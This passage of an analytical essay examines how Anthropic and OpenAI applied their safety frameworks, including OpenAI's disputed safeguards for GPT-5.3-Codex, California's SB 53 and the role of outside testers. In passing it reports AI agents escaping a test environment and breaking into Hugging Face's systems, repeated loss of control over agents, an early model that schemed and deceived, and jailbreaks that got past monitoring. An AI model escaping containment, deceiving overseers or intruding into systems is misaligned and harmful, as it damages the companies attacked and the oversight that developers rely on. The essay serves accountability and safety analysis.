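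A reader of the journalist's article suggested another defence, that Anthropic had perhaps not "reached" ASL-3, and so had technically kept its word, because it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. The spokesperson did not use this argument, and it would excuse too long a delay. Anthropic never settled whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Until September 2026, it did not write that it judged any model to have the corresponding ability. If the promise had depended on such a finding, Anthropic could have sold models under ASL-3 for 15 months without having to define the next level. A company also has more need of a clear description of the next threshold when it can't tell whether its model has passed the current one.

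Anthropic did not break the policy in force when it released Opus 4, because it had already changed the promise under its own rules. The objection applies better to October 2024, when Anthropic removed a public commitment in a way few readers would have noticed.

### The safeguards OpenAI left out for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI applied this designation because it could not rule out that the model reached High, although it had no "definitive evidence" that it did.

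OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each took three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid notice. It had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model to pass all three. In the test of whole attacks on simulated networks, the model solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI regarded strong results on all three tests as necessary for High ability but not sufficient, partly because the simulated networks were not as well defended as a real target. It therefore could no longer use the tests to rule out High ability, but the results did not show that the model had reached that threshold.

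OpenAI's framework lists four safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity. The table compares them with what the company reported for GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Safeguard in the framework | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Security controls that meet the High standard | Access controls, monitoring and limits on outgoing data to protect the model's weights |
| Safeguards against misuse before external release | Refusal training, two layers of automated monitoring, and identity checks for people who often do high-risk security work |
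| Safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use | Some monitoring, which OpenAI did not consider adequate for a formal safeguards report; it argued that the framework did not require one |
| Contributions to better cyberdefence | Special access for vetted defenders and free security scanning for some open-source projects |

The dispute concerned the third safeguard, which protects against a model that deceives its developers or works against them. In a note in the system card, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require this safeguard only when High capability in cybersecurity occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

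OpenAI's framework lists each risk in one column and the matching safeguards in another. The safeguards column requires misalignment safeguards unconditionally. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, in the explanation of why a model that is good at hacking could be dangerous inside the company. Another part of the framework gives some support to OpenAI's reading. It lists long-range autonomy among the abilities still under study and suggests requiring a safeguards report on misalignment in response if the model is also High in some area.

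A third passage in the framework counts against OpenAI. It says that a safeguards report on a possibly misaligned model can claim, for example, that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. On that reading, OpenAI should have written the report and argued in it that the model was not autonomous enough to do severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group would then have had to be "confident" in the case before recommending deployment.

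On OpenAI's reading, a developer has to write a report only once there is reason to think that the model is autonomous. The company wrote that it did not yet have evidence of long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies. OpenAI thus applied the rule-out standard to the model's hacking ability and something close to the positive-evidence standard to its autonomy, in the same system card.

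The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model keep making progress on hard problems over tens of hours. But when the security laboratory Irregular tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of realistic multi-stage attacks, it solved none of them. OpenAI could reasonably doubt that the model was autonomous enough to be dangerous, but it had similar doubts about the model's hacking ability and took precautions anyway.

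OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of coding models for about five months, but it did so after the event and could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI believed the results suggested that the models had a low tendency to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found little covert deception. However, it rated GPT-5.3-Codex much better at sabotage than earlier models and warned that such gains weaken any safety case based on what a model cannot do.

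Determined attackers could also get past some of the misuse safeguards that OpenAI did apply. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours attacking an important part of the monitoring system and found six universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that these did not block the release, because users who got past one layer would still face others. A precautionary designation requires safeguards that OpenAI's leaders consider sufficient, and the framework sets no minimum success rate for them.

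By July, it was hard to doubt that OpenAI's newer models had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed, and that the company paused access. That same month, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later concluded from simulations that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. The attack was the kind of harm the disputed requirement was about, because it arose inside the company without a malicious user. But it involved stronger models in a cybersecurity test, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards in February.

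OpenAI did apply such safeguards to GPT-6 Astra in September. It wrote in the system card that the framework required them even for internal use, "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This explanation follows OpenAI's February interpretation, although the company had not yet published the clearer text it had promised.

### What California's law adds

Because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, this disagreement over wording became a legal question. The law, in force since January 2026, also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by violating its framework. It argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since a weaker predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing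 tasks unaided, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company said it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Only the state can seek a penalty over such a complaint. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the Attorney General enforces the law and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and whether the release broke the law remains unsettled.

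In August, the office opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and it served a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It announced a lawsuit over the attack in mid-November (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring, failed to follow its own internal policies, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court has yet to test these claims. If the office wins on the internal policies claim, it would show that a company can face legal consequences for breaking its safety promises even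 without a law written for AI.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a second complaint that the Midas Project made in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. It then published system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without any tiers. One of the categories is loss of control, which the older Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

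Having two documents makes it harder to tell which promises are legally enforceable. When OpenAI published the newer document, it described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical, and OpenAI's precautionary designations belong there too. If a rule appears only in that framework, OpenAI could argue that breaking it does not violate SB 53.

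The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company can clearly break a commitment to provide a specific safeguard at a specific score, but almost never a promise to "consider" safeguards "as appropriate". In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

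### How a designation ends

Anthropic called the safeguards on Opus 4 provisional and OpenAI called its High ratings precautionary, which suggests that the companies might reverse these decisions. But none of the precautions described so far has ended with a finding that the model fell short of the threshold. The precaution for Astra ended with a finding that the model had crossed it, and the one for Opus 4 never led to a finding either way. OpenAI extended its cybersecurity precaution within a month from a coding model to GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes as the company's first general-purpose model with High safeguards in that area.

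Neither company has specified what evidence would end a precaution, though OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-5.3-Codex suggests what it would take. OpenAI had cleared earlier models because each failed a test that any High model should pass, and it could withdraw GPT-5.3-Codex's rating in the same way, with a harder test that the model fails. But a model can be High either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws, so OpenAI would need convincing failures on both. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of CyScenarioBench, but that is evidence only against its ability to automate whole attacks. In biology, OpenAI has said that laboratory studies might change its mind, but not how small the uplift would have to be.

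Once a developer has released a stronger model, it gains little from proving that the old one was harmless, but in cybersecurity its customers might gain a good deal. OpenAI set its monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex to miss as little as possible, and on a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 37% of the prompts and 24% of the answers they flagged belonged to the restricted categories. OpenAI also sent some high-risk requests to a weaker model, and Fortune (2026) reported that it initially withheld full API access, which would let customers automate the model at scale. A security researcher who runs into these limits can apply for trusted access but has no way to ask OpenAI to reconsider the model's rating.

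OpenAI's framework also allows it to loosen a model's safeguards without changing the model's rating if another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. The protection that comes with a designation could therefore depend on how well competitors protect their own models.

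### What outside testers can settle

Outside testers have no formal part in deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework commits the company to working with them if it decides that a model warrants this, and "when available and feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group may seek independent opinions. Employees have slightly firmer rights. They can report suspected breaches, which the company promises to investigate, and can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

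Testers' published results can conflict with the developer's. OpenAI rated Astra Critical partly because the model had broken into a hardened browser and operating system in OpenAI's own laboratory. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its largest test had 226 challenges on real, current software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group, which Irregular calls Elite. Astra found a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that ordinary users would have.

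Irregular's failure to get an attack to work does not refute OpenAI's finding, because test results are only lower bounds on a model's capability. The difficulty groups are also imprecise. Irregular assigned them by prediction, and Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges (17%) than on Easy ones (14%). Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems and did not comment on the Critical rating.

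Outside testers can raise a rating much more easily than they can lower one, provided they have enough time and access to the model. If a company decides that a model is below a threshold and a tester then gets it to do what the threshold describes, the company has to change its verdict or explain why the result does not count.

On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute published results that support OpenAI's verdict. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's designers had reviewed its security and did not plant a route in, so a model had to find one itself. Both Astra models solved the task with their cyber safeguards switched off. The task resembles what one of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical describes, which is new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

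After the Hugging Face attack in July, several campaigners publicly challenged OpenAI's cybersecurity rating of the models involved, arguing that they must be Critical. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Calvin asking whether OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI did not answer directly and promised a technical report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework made the models Critical, but conceded that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and that the ones in the attack might not have been severe enough.

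In September OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not designated either of the July models Critical. Irregular's outside testing found Sol much weaker than Astra, which fits OpenAI's verdict. The public has no comparable evidence about the unreleased model. The campaigners had only the account of the attack, and could not repeat the attack or run further tests.

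Testers may also be reluctant to criticise a company's verdict because they depend on the company for early access. They do sometimes object to a company's plans for a model. Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of how often it schemed and deceived, and Anthropic published the advice. But Apollo was objecting to how an unfinished version behaved, not disputing whether the model had crossed a capability threshold.

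### Making the reasoning easier to check

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do far better by adopting practices already in use. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

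The scores rate what companies have written, which can differ from what they do. OpenAI took precautions in biology that its framework did not clearly require, and a study of the text does not count these. Anthropic's score also predates its February 2026 rewrite. The study is still a useful guide to how easily an outsider could show that a company had broken its word, and the companies scored poorly.

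Stelling and colleagues endorse an approach in which a company first states a limit on risk, as a probability and a severity of harm. The company then pairs each warning score with a standard that its safeguards must meet, leaves a safety margin, and pauses if the safeguards fall short. Under this approach, passing the three hacking tests would have been the warning for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the framework would already have specified how well OpenAI's internal monitoring had to work. OpenAI could not have decided after seeing the results that the requirement did not apply.

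Anthropic gave up both fixed tests and a numerical margin, which is a reason to doubt that the whole scheme would last. A company could instead fix the standard of proof in advance and leave the tests open. For each threshold, it would state what it assumes when the evidence is inconclusive, and whether a precautionary designation brings all the duties of a finding that the model has crossed the threshold or only some of them. These rules would not need rewriting whenever a benchmark became saturated. They would also have settled whether a provisional activation counted as reaching ASL-3, and whether OpenAI had to rule out autonomy or could wait for evidence of it.

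Collman and colleagues' proposal that companies publish probabilities would help with the autonomy question too. Suppose OpenAI had estimated a 20% chance that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity and a 20% chance that it had long-range autonomy. The company would then have had to explain why it acted on one and not the other. It might have had a good reason, such as that real-time monitoring of all internal use cost much more than filters on the public product, but readers could have judged that reason for themselves.

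To settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, someone outside the company would have had to read the whole case and judge whether the conclusion followed. More hacking tests would not have settled it, because a number does not show whether the reasoning behind it is sound. Few frameworks provide for such a review, even inside the company. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail.

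An outside reviewer would also need to see more than the public does. OpenAI's system card summarises an internal safeguards report that the company keeps private, partly because the details could help attackers. California's Attorney General complains of receiving little beyond public material and redacted documents in response to subpoenas. A reviewer bound by confidentiality could read the full report and publish only a judgment of its reasoning. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, but guarantees one only when the company finds that a model has crossed a threshold. When the company is unsure, a review happens only if it chooses to have one or the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.
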